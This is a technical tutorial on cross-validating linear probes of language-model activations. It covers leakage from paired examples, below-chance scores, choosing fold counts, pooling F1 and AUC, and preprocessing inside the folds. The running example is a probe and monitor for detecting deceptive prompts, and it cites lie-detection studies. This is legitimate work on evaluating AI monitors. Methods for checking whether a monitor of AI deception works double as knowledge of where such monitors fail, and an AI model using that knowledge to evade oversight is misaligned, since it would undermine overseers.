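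Marks reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs to check that accuracies far below 50% don't appear with a larger dataset. Each input was a randomly generated text followed by either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, then by "true" or "false", then by "banana" or "shed". This is a reasonable check on the probing code, but it changed the content of the data as well as the amount, so it can't show that countries caused the original low scores. A more direct test would be to count the true statements about each country in the training set and see whether the probe's errors follow those counts.

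One commenter proposed drawing both the training set and the test set with replacement from the full data. This removes the negative correlation, but it can put the same statement in both sets. For these data, keeping each statement in the same set as its negation is cleaner. The two have opposite truth values and mention the same country, so exactly half of the training statements about each country will be true.

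### Near-copies with opposite labels

A statement and its negation are the smallest set with a fixed number of true statements, because exactly one of them is true. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a rule that copies the label of the most similar training example is always wrong when that example is the other statement in the pair.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, encountered this problem with a probe for conflicts between a passage and a model's own knowledge. The probe's training data came from NQ-Swap, which pairs questions with passages where another name or date of the same type replaces the correct answer. Each example supplies two rows of nearly identical text, one with the altered passage and one without the conflict. Yen trained a probe on 852 activations from these rows at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight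 model from Alibaba.

When Yen split the rows at random, the held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. When Yen split by example, keeping both rows of a pair on the same side of the split, it rose to 0.56. The best layer's accuracy under this split was about 0.88.

The simple linear probe from the section on grouping shows why accuracy drops. Each near-copy of a test example in the training set pushes the test example's score towards the near-copy's label. If the two have opposite labels, the push is just as strong but towards the wrong answer.

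Suppose the invented dataset had 120 scenarios, each with one deceptive and one honest wording, and the activations contained no information about deception. Under a random five-fold split, about 80% of the test prompts would have their partner, the other wording of the same scenario, in the training set. With 4,096 dimensions, the simple probe's expected accuracy would be about 35% if partners share 10% of their variance, and about 10% if they share half. A grouped split would give 50% in both cases.

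A real signal counteracts this effect because it is the only reliable difference between the partners. That is probably why accuracy fell so far at layer 8 in Yen's data, where the signal is weak. The near-perfect signal in Goel and colleagues' data would also explain why their opposite-label pairs lowered accuracy so little.

A leaky split can therefore distort the scores by different amounts at different layers, which makes them unreliable even for ranking the layers. Yen concludes that held-out accuracy under such a split should not be used to choose a layer.

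### Below-chance scores with balanced folds and unrelated examples

Scores can fall below chance even when every fold is balanced and no two examples are related. Brain-imaging researchers met this problem early because they often train linear classifiers on a few dozen noisy recordings. In *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) measured the cross-validated accuracy of linear classifiers on artificial datasets that varied in size and signal strength. When there were few examples and the signal was weak, the distribution of accuracies was skewed, with some far below chance but the most common values above it. Accuracies somewhat above chance were therefore more frequent than they would be under the usual symmetric curve.

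Their explanation again relies on a fixed total, this time of the measurements rather than the labels. Etzel (2016) illustrates it in a blog post, *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, using a toy dataset with two classes of 12 examples and one measurement per example. The true class averages are −0.1 and 0.1, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, so the classes overlap almost completely. Etzel ran a three-fold cross-validation that held out four examples of each class at a time. In one fold, the class with the higher average in the training set had the lower average in the test set, and the classifier got one of the eight test examples right.

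The earlier equation shows when this happens. Let D be the difference between the two class averages in the whole dataset. Applying the equation to each class separately, with k balanced folds, gives

D_train = (k D − D_test) / (k − 1)

If D is positive, the training and test differences have the same sign only when D_test lies between 0 and k × D. When D is close to zero, this range is tiny, so the classifier learns the two classes the wrong way round in almost every fold. Averaging over folds therefore doesn't help.

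When the classes have clearly different averages by coincidence, the range is wide and most folds score above chance. Over many datasets of independent examples with no signal, the datasets that score above chance balance those that score below it, and the average accuracy is 50%. The equation therefore doesn't imply that a method is biased downwards on average. It explains why a single small dataset can give 35% in fold after fold, and why agreement between folds isn't evidence of a real effect.

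Because of the lopsided distribution, Jamalabadi and colleagues advise against using accuracy to measure the strength of an effect, and against many standard significance tests. They recommend randomization tests, which compare the score with scores obtained after randomly reassigning the labels. They also found that using only two folds was generally more sensitive to real effects, though the average accuracies were often considerably lower.

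### Has the probe learned the opposite?

Reversing every prediction of the probe for Yen's layer 8 would raise its accuracy from 0.244 to 0.756, but the reversed probe would do well only on test rows whose partners it had trained on. On new examples, it would be right about 44% of the time, judging by the split that kept pairs together, so the low score is not evidence of a useful probe with its labels swapped.

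A probe that scores below chance probably hasn't learned the opposite of the correct rule. If the examples are independent and the split is random, activations and labels are related in the same way in the training and test sets, apart from chance, so a rule that really holds in one set can't really be reversed in the other. Persistent scores well below chance must therefore come from a coincidence in the data, related examples, unbalanced folds or a mistake in the code. Etzel likewise says that below-chance accuracies in brain imaging tend to appear when a study has little power, and that they indicate poor performance.

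Accuracy on a small test fold can fall well below 50% by chance alone. A fold of the invented dataset has 12 scenarios. If the probe guesses and treats all four wordings of a scenario alike, it will get four or fewer scenarios right, an accuracy of 33% or less, in 19% of folds.

A reversal can be real when the test data differ in kind from the training data. Suppose a model's activations represent both whether a statement is true and the XOR of its truth with the presence of "not". In a training set without negations, the two features are identical, so a probe may rely on either. On negated statements, the XOR is the opposite of the truth value, so a probe that relies mainly on the XOR will label true statements false.

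Even then, a low score on new data is weak evidence by itself. Yen applied the NQ-Swap probes to a different task, detecting claims in which the model had replaced a fact from a biography with its own knowledge. The AUCs were 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11. Yen compared them with the AUCs of 1,000 random directions in activation space, and both fell within the range that covered 95% of the random directions at their layer. Those ranges were 0.6 to 0.9 wide, so an arbitrary direction can separate these classes well, with an AUC far above or far below 0.5. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the model represents the two kinds of conflict in opposite ways. An earlier below-chance result of 0.397, for a Mistral model, did not reproduce, and Yen withdrew it.

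Comparing a score with scores from shuffled labels doesn't always reveal the cause either. A reader of Etzel's post had a classifier that used neural responses to tell which of two sounds the subject had heard. Its accuracy was about 30%, but rose to the expected 50% when the labels were randomized. Etzel replied that something was wrong, most likely a labelling or processing error, and suggested checking whether every fold had the same number of each sound. Paired data would also produce this pattern. If Yen's labels were shuffled row by row, partners would no longer always have opposite labels, so the shuffled scores would centre on 50% and the real score would look significantly low. That would show that the labels were related to the structure of the dataset, which the pairing already guarantees.

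When a probe scores below chance, the useful first step is to count the examples of each class in every fold, and within every country, template or other subset that the probe might recognise. The next step is to rerun the evaluation with related examples in the same fold and the classes balanced across folds. If the score returns to around 50%, the original split was the likely cause. If it stays low over several random assignments to folds, the labels and the code should be checked, and then the probe can be tested on fresh examples from the same source, where a real reversal would persist.

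### Stratifying and grouping at the same time

A grouped split that ignores the labels can leave the classes uneven. Randomly dividing the 60 invented scenarios into folds of 12 gives a fold exactly six of each class only about a quarter of the time, and at least nine of one class about a tenth of the time. If the test fold has nine deceptive scenarios, the training set has 21 deceptive and 27 honest ones. A rule that always predicts the larger class in the training set then gets only three of the 12 test scenarios right.

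The solution is to stratify the groups instead of the rows, as in the original five-fold run, where every fold had six deceptive and six honest scenarios. Every training set then has 24 scenarios of each class. *StratifiedGroupKFold* in scikit-learn automates this. It places the groups one at a time, each in the fold where it keeps the class shares most even:

```python
cv = StratifiedGroupKFold(n_splits=5, shuffle=True, random_state=0)
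for train, test in cv.split(X, y, groups):
    print(len(set(groups[test])), y[test].mean())
```

For the invented dataset, this should print 12 and 0.5 five times. Printing the figures is useful because the function uses the best balance it can find, which may be poor if the groups differ a lot in size.

Pairs with opposite labels need no separate stratification. Keeping each pair together gives every fold equal numbers of both classes automatically.

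A property other than the label may also need balancing. In the India example, one could stratify by the combination of country and truth value, which puts one true and one false statement about India in each of five folds. This measures accuracy on new statements about countries in the training set. To measure accuracy on countries the probe has not trained on, one could instead put all statements about a country in the same fold. With 60 scenarios, stratifying by several properties at once soon becomes impossible, because most combinations would have fewer members than there are folds.

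### When the groups are too few or too uneven

The number of folds should be no larger than the number of groups in the rarer class. If there are only four deceptive scenarios, at least one of five folds will have none, so there should be at most four folds. With so few groups, the score will be very uncertain however they are divided, and collecting five more deceptive scenarios will help more than adding new wordings of the existing four.

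When groups are scarce, leaving out one at a time keeps as many as possible for training, but it has the same problem as leave-one-out. Removing one deceptive scenario from the invented dataset leaves 29 deceptive and 30 honest ones, so the majority rule predicts "honest" and again scores 0%. Holding out one deceptive and one honest scenario together avoids this.

Groups of very different sizes are harder to balance, and limiting the number of examples per group is again the simplest fix. If that would discard too much data, one can generate a few thousand random assignments of whole groups to folds and keep the one with the most even class shares across folds. This is legitimate if the choice depends only on the labels and group sizes. Choosing the split with the best probe accuracy would be a form of leakage.

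Weighting helps with any imbalance that remains. In scikit-learn, *class_weight="balanced"* gives both classes the same total weight in training, so a probe with no signal does not favour the larger class. Balanced accuracy gives the classes equal weight in the test score, provided that the fold has examples of both. Neither corrects an imbalance within a subset such as a country. Moving some of a large group's rows to another fold would even out the numbers, but it would again put related examples in both the training and test sets.

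Stratified folds keep the class ratio of the dataset. The invented dataset is half deceptive because its builder chose to include 30 scenarios of each kind, so every test fold is half deceptive too. If only one prompt in 100 is deceptive in deployment, false alarms will make up a far larger share of the probe's warnings there than in testing.

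## Choosing the number of folds and combining their scores

Accuracy on the five folds of the invented dataset was 0.79, 0.69, 0.83, 0.71 and 0.73. Each fold could have been the test set of a single 80/20 split, so a researcher who made only one split could have reported an accuracy as low as 0.69 or as high as 0.83 with the same data and type of probe. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), a review of evaluation methods, advises against relying on a single split when the dataset is small.

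Cross-validation tests every example once, which removes much of this luck. The researcher still has to decide how many folds to use and how to turn their results into one number.

### What changes with the number of folds

More folds mean larger training sets and smaller test sets. To see how much the training size might matter, suppose that a probe trained on n scenarios has an expected accuracy of 0.85 − 4.8/n. This comes to 0.75 for 48 scenarios and 0.77 for all 60. The last column of the table shows how far each design would then underestimate a probe trained on everything:

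| Design | Training scenarios (prompts) | Test scenarios (prompts) per fold | Probes per layer | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 80/20 split | 48 (192) | 12 (48) | 1 | 0.020 |
| 5-fold | 48 (192) | 12 (48) | 5 | 0.020 |
| 10-fold | 54 (216) | 6 (24) | 10 | 0.009 |
| Leave one scenario out | 59 (236) | 1 (4) | 60 | 0.001 |
| 5-fold, repeated 20 times | 48 (192) | 12 (48) | 100 | 0.020 |

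With two folds, the underestimate would be 0.08. Real learning curves differ, but comparing the scores after training on 24, 36 and 48 scenarios gives a rough idea of the curve. If the score barely rises between 36 and 48, the underestimate with five folds is very small.

Computing time is rarely a reason to use fewer folds. The language model computes the activations once, and a logistic regression on a few hundred examples is quick to train. Even 20 repetitions of 5-fold cross-validation at all 32 layers need only 3,200 small fits. The number of fits grows quickly, however, if each one includes its own search for the best settings.

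### The evidence for ten folds

The usual advice to use ten folds owes much to *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995). Kohavi ran two learning algorithms, the decision-tree program C4.5 and a naive Bayes classifier, more than half a million times on six real datasets and one with random labels. To approximate the true accuracy at a given training size, Kohavi trained on a random sample of that size, tested on the rest of the dataset, and repeated this 500 times.

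Cross-validation with two or five folds underestimated accuracy. Most estimates were reasonably good with ten folds and almost unbiased with twenty. Stratifying the folds reduced the shortfall. On one dataset, it raised the estimate by 2.8% with two folds and 1.9% with five. But using more folds did not always make the estimates steadier. For C4.5, leave-one-out gave highly variable results on three of the seven datasets.

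Kohavi recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for choosing between classifiers, even when there is enough computing power for more folds. An underestimate of accuracy that affects all the classifiers equally doesn't change which one scores highest, so this bias matters less for choosing between them than for reporting the accuracy itself.

Decision trees are also a harder case than most probes, because removing a few examples can change a tree a lot, whereas logistic regression with an L2 penalty usually changes less. Kohavi proved that if removing a fold leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, the variance of the estimated accuracy is p(1 − p)/n regardless of the number of folds, where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of independent examples. For p = 0.75 and 60 scenarios whose four wordings are always right or wrong together, n is 60 and the standard deviation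 is 5.6 percentage points. Switching between five and ten folds changes the expected score by about one point in the table above.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, suggest starting with five or ten folds and warn against treating Kohavi's result as a universal rule. Either number is reasonable for the invented dataset. Ten folds are better if the learning curve is still steep, while five leave more scenarios of each class in every test fold.

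The main alternative to cross-validation is the bootstrap, which trains on examples drawn at random with replacement and tests on the examples not drawn. One version, the .632 bootstrap, adds 0.632 times the accuracy on the undrawn examples to 0.368 times the training accuracy. Kohavi showed that this estimate is too high for a classifier that memorises random labels. It gives 0.632 × 50% + 0.368 × 100% = 68.4%, when the right answer is 50%. A lightly penalised probe with 4,096 weights trained on 240 examples would have the same problem.

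Efron and Tibshirani (1997) introduced a corrected version, the .632+ rule, which gives the training accuracy less weight when overfitting is severe. It substantially outperformed cross-validation in their 24 simulation experiments. Anyone using it on the invented dataset would have to draw whole scenarios, because drawing individual rows would again put rows from the same scenario in both the training and test sets.

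### Leaving out one scenario, or one pair

Leave-one-out on the invented dataset should leave out one scenario at a time. Leaving out one row at a time would always put the other three prompts from the test prompt's scenario in the training set, which causes more leakage than a random five-fold split.

Even when each fold is a whole scenario, leave-one-out has disadvantages besides the below-chance scores explained in the previous section. Each test fold contains only one class, so the researcher can't compute balanced accuracy or AUC within a fold. They have to combine the scores of 60 different probes first, which causes problems for AUC that the next part describes.

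*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) discusses a better way to estimate AUC. This method holds out one positive and one negative example, trains a probe on everything else, and checks which of the two gets the higher score. It repeats this for every possible pair, and the AUC is the share of pairs ordered correctly. Each comparison uses two scores from the same probe, and each probe is trained on nearly all the data.

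The invented dataset has 30 × 30 = 900 pairs of one deceptive and one honest scenario, so this takes 900 probes per layer, or 28,800 for all 32 layers. The design is most attractive when one class is very small. With five deceptive scenarios and 30 honest ones, it needs only 150 probes per layer, and ordinary cross-validation could have at most five folds.

### When the average and the pooled score differ

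There are two ways to combine results across folds. A fold average is the mean of a metric computed separately in each fold. A pooled score is the metric computed once on the out-of-fold results of all examples.

For plain accuracy, averaging the fold scores and pooling the predictions give the same result if the folds are equal in size. In the original run, the five fold accuracies average 0.75, and 180 of the 240 pooled predictions are correct, which is also 0.75. The results can differ if the folds are unequal. If one fold has 90 of 100 examples right and another has 10 of 20 right, the average accuracy is 0.70 and the pooled accuracy is 0.83. Weighting each fold's accuracy by its size removes the difference.

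F1 is different. It combines recall with precision, which is the share of the probe's warnings that are correct. With TP for true positives, FP for false alarms and FN for missed positives,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose two folds each contain two deceptive prompts, and there are no false alarms. The probe tested on the first fold detects both deceptive prompts, so its F1 is 4/4 = 1. The probe tested on the second detects neither, so its precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Counting its F1 as 0 gives a fold average of 0.50. Pooling the counts gives TP = 2, FP = 0 and FN = 2, for an F1 of 4/6, or about 0.67. A program that skips the undefined fold would report 1.00 for the same predictions.

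Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found that F1 in real results changed with the way the folds were combined. They trained a linear classifier on a text dataset in which 15 of 1,504 documents were positive, using four stratified folds. F1 was 58% from pooled counts, 69% as a fold average, and 73% when they averaged precision and recall over the folds first. For another class, the classifier for one fold predicted no positives, which left that fold's F1 undefined. F1 was then 77% from pooled counts, 67% as a fold average that counted the undefined fold as zero, and 89% as an average that skipped it.

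To find out which method is most accurate, they ran a million simulations of ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples. They set the classifier's true precision and recall in advance, for instance both at 80%, so the true F1 was known. They then drew the number of correct detections and false alarms in each fold at random. Pooling the counts across folds gave an almost unbiased estimate of F1. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gave estimates that were too low, because missing one positive lowers a fold's F1 by more than finding an extra one raises it. Skipping folds where F1 was undefined made the estimates too high, because those were the folds in which the classifier did worst.

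The errors were largest when positives were rare. A researcher with three deceptive examples per fold should therefore add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives across folds before computing F1.

### Why pooling can lower the AUC

For AUC, Forman and Scholz recommend the opposite, which is to compute it in each fold and take the average. Pooling can lower the AUC even when each probe ranks its own prompts correctly. Suppose the probe in fold A gives the deceptive prompt 0.9 and the honest one 0.6, and another probe in fold B gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Both rankings are correct, so the fold average is 1.0. Pooling creates four pairs of deceptive and honest prompts, and in one of them the deceptive prompt from fold B (0.4) scores below the honest prompt from fold A (0.6), so the pooled AUC is 3/4 = 0.75.

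Scores from different folds aren't directly comparable because different training sets give the probes different weights and offsets. Forman and Scholz saw this with real text data, where four folds had AUCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%. The average was 92%, but the AUC of the pooled scores was only 80%. Probes are likely to have the same problem if the penalty is chosen separately for each fold, because a weaker penalty allows larger weights and therefore more extreme scores.

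Pooling can even produce an AUC below 0.5 when there is no signal. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (Mozaffari and Nadi, 2026) tested this in simulations of eye-tracking studies, where each participant contributes several recordings. When each participant had recordings from both classes, the pooled AUC averaged 0.49 to 0.50. When all of a participant's recordings belonged to one class, as with a scenario in the invented dataset, it averaged 0.43 to 0.44. These runs used folds with uneven class shares. In later runs with balanced folds and an AUC that compared only examples in the same fold, the average was 0.50 to 0.51.

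The later runs changed both the folds and the metric, so they don't show how much of the bias came from pooling alone. Balancing the folds should remove much of the bias, because probes trained on the same mix of classes have more similar offsets.

Fold averages can also be unreliable when folds are tiny. In *Validating the Validation*, Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019) re-examined a benchmark of methods for predicting whether chemical compounds are active. In one small experiment, the three test folds had 3, 1 and 6 inactive compounds. A support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) had AUCs of 0.38, 0.97 and 0.68 in these folds, averaging 0.67, while a neural network averaged 0.57. The 0.97 counts for a third of the support vector machine's average, even though it depends entirely on where the classifier ranked a single inactive compound.

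Mozaffari and Nadi use a simple improvement: they weight each fold's AUC by its number of positive-negative pairs. In the chemical example, this would lower the support vector machine's average to about 0.61 and leave the neural network's at 0.57, removing most of the apparent advantage. In the invented dataset, all the folds have the same number of pairs, so the weights make no difference.

In scikit-learn, *cross_val_score* returns one score per fold, and *cross_val_predict* returns the out-of-fold scores for pooling:

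```python
fold_auc = cross_val_score(probe, X, y, groups=groups, cv=cv,
                           scoring="roc_auc").mean()
scores = cross_val_predict(probe, X, y, groups=groups, cv=cv,
                           method="decision_function")
pooled_auc = roc_auc_score(y, scores)
```

If *fold_auc* is much higher than *pooled_auc*, the probes rank well but their scores are on different scales.

### Two recent probe studies

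Current probe studies use both methods. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, trained probes to detect factors that affect blame, such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. They had two kinds of story in two languages and ran a separate cross-validation for each of the four combinations. For each combination, they averaged the folds' balanced accuracies without weighting. For the plots that summarise all four, they pooled the held-out predictions and computed balanced accuracy once.

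Yu and colleagues pooled yes-or-no predictions, so differences in score scale between probes matter less than they would for a pooled AUC. However, pooling datasets with different class shares can also inflate balanced accuracy. Suppose one dataset has 90 positives and 10 negatives, and another has 10 positives and 90 negatives. Two useless probes that always choose the larger class in their own dataset each have a balanced accuracy of 0.50. When their predictions are pooled, 90 of the 100 positives and 90 of the 100 negatives are correct, so the balanced accuracy is 0.90. Yu and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight in training, which discourages this behaviour, and their control probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance. Their results are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of pooling, but reporting the four separate averages alongside the pooled figure would rule this out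 more directly.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) pooled the out-of-fold scores from five folds and computed one AUC for each task and layer. They inserted activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, and used probes to predict whether this would lead to the right answer. The AUC averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks for Llama 3.1 8B.

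They rescaled the activations and balanced the classes in every training set, which should keep the five probes' scores on similar scales. However, they also chose the penalty separately for each fold, from values between 0.0001 and 1,000, and this could have made the scales differ. The AUCs of individual folds varied little, with a median standard deviation of 0.011 across tasks, so the probes ranked about equally well. This doesn't show that their scores were comparable. If they weren't, the pooled figures probably understate how well each probe ranks.

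### The right number for a monitor with a fixed threshold

A deployed monitor usually has one probe and one threshold, and flags every input that scores above the threshold. The fold-averaged AUC measures how well such a probe ranks inputs, but not how well a particular threshold separates them. In the example with folds A and B, a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both prompts in fold A and neither in fold B, so half of its decisions would be wrong even though the fold-averaged AUC is 1.0.

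To evaluate a monitor that uses a threshold on probe scores, the researcher applies the threshold to every out-of-fold score, adds up the correct detections, misses and false alarms over all the folds, and computes recall, the false-alarm rate or F1 from the pooled counts. If the threshold comes from the data, the researcher has to set it separately in each fold, using the same rule and only that fold's training examples.

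The pooled AUC compares scores from different probes, but the monitor will have only one probe, so the pooled AUC is not a substitute. It is still useful as a warning that scores may shift between probes. Any two of the five probes differ in a quarter of their training scenarios. If that difference shifts the scores a lot, a threshold that suited the cross-validation probes may not suit the final probe.

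The same question arises when examples come in groups. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), a study of classifiers that judge whether people perform exercises correctly, compares pooled AUC with AUC computed separately for each person. It concludes that neither is always the right measure for deployment. A monitor that compares a user's messages only with each other needs good rankings within each user, while a monitor that applies one threshold to everybody also needs scores that are comparable between users.

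### What repeating the split can and cannot fix

The result of a five-fold run depends on which scenarios share a fold. There are about 350 billion ways to choose six deceptive and six honest scenarios for one test fold, and a single run uses five of them. Repeated k-fold cross-validation shuffles the scenarios with a new seed, runs all the folds again, and averages the results. Kohavi describes repeating the runs as a better approximation of the average over every possible division.

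Baygin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a constructed example of 120 cases, 20 of them positive. Across twenty random splits with 18 test cases each, accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%. Across twenty repetitions of stratified five-fold cross-validation, it ranged from 85.8% to 90.8%. They credit the narrower range to stratification, but another likely reason is that each repetition tests all 120 cases.

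Repetition reduces luck in the division, but it can't reduce luck in which examples someone collected. If the 60 scenarios happen to be unusually easy, they will be easy in every repetition. The variance of the reported score is roughly

(variance from the sample) + (variance from the division) / R

where R is the number of repetitions. Suppose the standard deviation from the sample is 5.6 percentage points, as calculated earlier, and the standard deviation from the division is 2 points. One run then has a total standard deviation of 5.9 points, and 20 repetitions lower it to 5.6. Further repetitions would achieve almost nothing, whereas 60 new scenarios would reduce the larger part to about 4 points.

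Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, used separate simulations to show how results vary with the sample drawn and with the way it is divided. In one simulation, simulated laboratories each collected their own small sample from the same population. With 20 examples and a true accuracy of about 90%, some laboratories got results above 95% and others around 85%. In another, the laboratories shared one sample but divided it differently. Their results agreed more closely but were biased in a direction that depended on the shared sample.

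A narrow spread over seeds therefore shows only that how the data is divided into folds has little effect on the result. The 100 scores from 20 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation are not independent, and treating them as independent leads to false positives (see the section on error bars). Varying a seed that changes only the starting point of training is even less informative for logistic regression with an L2 penalty, since the solution is the same from any starting point.

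Repetition helps most when the researcher is comparing layers or types of probe whose scores are close. Within each repetition, every candidate should get the same folds, so that an easy or difficult division affects them all. Ten or twenty repetitions usually take little compute, and the researcher can stop when the average no longer changes enough to matter.

### Which probe to deploy

The probe to deploy is normally a new one, trained on all 240 prompts with the same procedure used in each fold, including any rescaling and choice of penalty. The reported score is a measure of that procedure rather than of this particular probe.

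The new probe may differ noticeably from the five that produced the score. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights of the five probes for each task and layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the least similar pair had a median cosine similarity of 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees. Probes with different directions can still have similar accuracy, but the difference is a reason not to treat them as copies of one classifier.

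Choosing the best of the five probes is usually a mistake. The probe that got 40 of 48 prompts right may have had the easiest test fold, and it trained on less data than the final probe will. Averaging the five sets of weights is more reasonable, but it produces a sixth, untested probe. None of the 240 prompts can be used to test it, because each one was used to train four of the five original probes.

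Measuring the accuracy of the deployed probe itself requires separate labelled scenarios. Setting aside 12 of the 60 would give a very imprecise estimate and weaken the probe, so it is often better to train on all 60 and label a new batch of examples once the monitor is running.

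## Keeping unlabelled test data separate and judging accuracy on it

A monitor in use mostly scores inputs that nobody has labelled. If the probe from the invented dataset runs on 10,000 prompts that users sent in one week, there are three sets of data: the labelled training data, which determine the probe's weights; the labelled test data, which are used only to measure its accuracy; and the 10,000 new prompts, which are the unlabelled pool.

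People often use "test data" for both of the last two, which makes it easy to mistakenly report the cross-validated 0.75 as the probe's accuracy on the pool. None of the pool's 10,000 prompts contributed to that figure, so it is only an estimate of accuracy on the pool, and it holds only as far as the pool resembles the 240 labelled prompts.

Labelled sets are often easier to classify than the unlabelled pool, because researchers tend to leave out examples that are hard to label. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested lie detectors on Chinese language models that often give false answers about censored topics. They counted a response as truthful only if it scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, mentioned more than half of the relevant facts and contradicted none. They excluded responses on which these measures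 disagreed. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) removed responses that a language model had labelled ambiguous. These exclusions make the results easier to interpret, but a deployed monitor also has to score ambiguous responses.

Some inputs in a pool may have no right answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that get true-or-false judgements from a language model without labels for the task itself, using a mix of solutions to maths problems and political opinions. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUC of over 0.8, but their scores for opinions were about as confident as their scores for maths, which a test on the maths problems alone would not have shown.

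### How test inputs leak without their labels

Researchers usually preprocess activations before training a probe. They may subtract the average activation (centring), divide each number by its standard deviation (scaling), or keep only the directions along which the activations vary most (principal components). Each of these steps estimates something from the data, so running them on all 240 prompts before the split lets the test prompts influence the probe, even though the steps use no test labels.

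Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, note that leading statisticians considered it safe to preprocess the whole dataset before cross-validation as long as the labels weren't used, and that the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* says so explicitly. Of the 20 papers they examined in the journal *Science* that used cross-validation, seven had preprocessed the whole dataset first. Their own examples, which predict a number rather than a class, show that the practice can make a model look either better or worse than it is.

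In one example, each data point belongs to one of 20 categories, and the model must predict a value that depends only on the category. A preprocessing step labels any category with just one data point as "rare", and the model predicts zero for those categories. With 20 training points and one test point, the test point counts towards its own category, so that category is less likely to be labelled rare. Their formulas give a 36% chance that the test point's category is rare, compared with 72% for a new point. If the values contain no noise, the measured error is therefore half the true error.

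The bias went the other way when the eight features with the highest variance were kept and a linear regression was then fitted to them. A feature can make the top eight because the test point has an extreme value on it, and an extreme value magnifies any error in the feature's weight. The measured error was too high in every simulation of this case. With 20 to 25 training points, it made the model look worse than always predicting zero, although the model did better than that on new data.

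The size of the bias depends on the number of features (p) and the number of training points (n). In a simplified version with one selected feature and one test point, Moscovich and Rosset proved that the bias disappears as n grows with p fixed. If n stays fixed and p grows, the bias approaches p/n. A probe with 4,096 inputs and 192 training prompts has a p/n of about 21. The theorem concerns squared error in a regression, so this figure can't be converted into points of accuracy, but it puts small probe datasets in the range where the bias can be serious.

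The risk depends on the preprocessing step. Centring on all 240 prompts is harmless for a logistic regression with an unpenalised offset, because subtracting the same vector from every activation only changes the offset. Scaling changes how strongly the penalty acts on each number in the activation, which usually matters little. Principal components are riskier because, after centring, 239 of them describe all 240 prompts exactly, including the test prompts, but miss part of the variation in any new prompt. Moscovich and Rosset cite an earlier study of gene data in which computing the components on all the data made cross-validation too optimistic.

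### Removing a confound inside and outside the folds

A confound is a property that correlates with the label but isn't what the probe should detect. For example, if deceptive answers are longer than honest ones, a probe may detect length instead of deception. Confound regression is meant to prevent this. For each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, it fits a line that predicts the number from the answer's length, then subtracts the prediction.

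Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested this method on brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. They tried to predict gender from local brain structure, with overall brain size as the confound. When they fitted the regression on the whole dataset before cross-validation, performance was significantly below chance in many analyses. In simulated data with no signal, accuracy fell as they added features or strengthened the correlation between the confound and the label, reaching 0% with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation.

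The equation for the difference between class averages, from the section on below-chance scores, explains the 0%. If the confound matches the label perfectly, regressing it out of the whole dataset makes the two class averages equal on every feature, so D = 0 and

D_train = −D_test / (k − 1)

Every difference the classifier can learn from the training set is then reversed in the test fold. A weaker correlation makes the differences smaller than they would be by chance, but doesn't force D to zero.

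Snoek and colleagues solved this by fitting the regression on the training folds only and applying the fitted lines to the test fold. Accuracy on the simulated data without signal then stayed at chance. Accuracy on the brain scans was lower than without correction but still above chance, which is plausible if brain size explained part of the original result.

They also tried dropping participants until gender and brain size were no longer correlated. This removed 46% of the participants in one analysis, yet performance often rose. In a simulated dataset that they picked to show the effect clearly, the classifier had misclassified 75% of the dropped examples and 20% of the kept ones. Discarding examples to balance a confound can therefore leave a test set that is too easy.

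Fitting the regression inside the folds doesn't solve every problem with confounds. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) warn in *Confound-leakage* that removing confounds can itself cause leakage. Removing a confound from the training and test data jointly can still give the right result, as it did in a simulation in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, where it correctly showed that only the confound connected the data to the target. It is sensible to report the probe's score with and without the correction, along with the score of a classifier that uses only the confound.

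### The right order of operations

Moscovich and Rosset recommend treating preprocessing as part of the learning algorithm. For each fold, this means:

1. Estimate the averages, scales, components and confound regressions from the training examples.
2. Transform the training examples and train the probe on them.
3. Apply the same transformation, without re-estimating anything, to the test examples and score them.

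A pipeline in scikit-learn does this automatically, because the cross-validation function refits the whole pipeline in every fold:

```python
probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), PCA(n_components=50),
                      LogisticRegression())
scores = cross_val_score(probe, X, y, groups=groups, cv=cv)
```

The usual mistake is to run the scaler on *X* in an earlier cell of the notebook and pass the result to *cross_val_score*.

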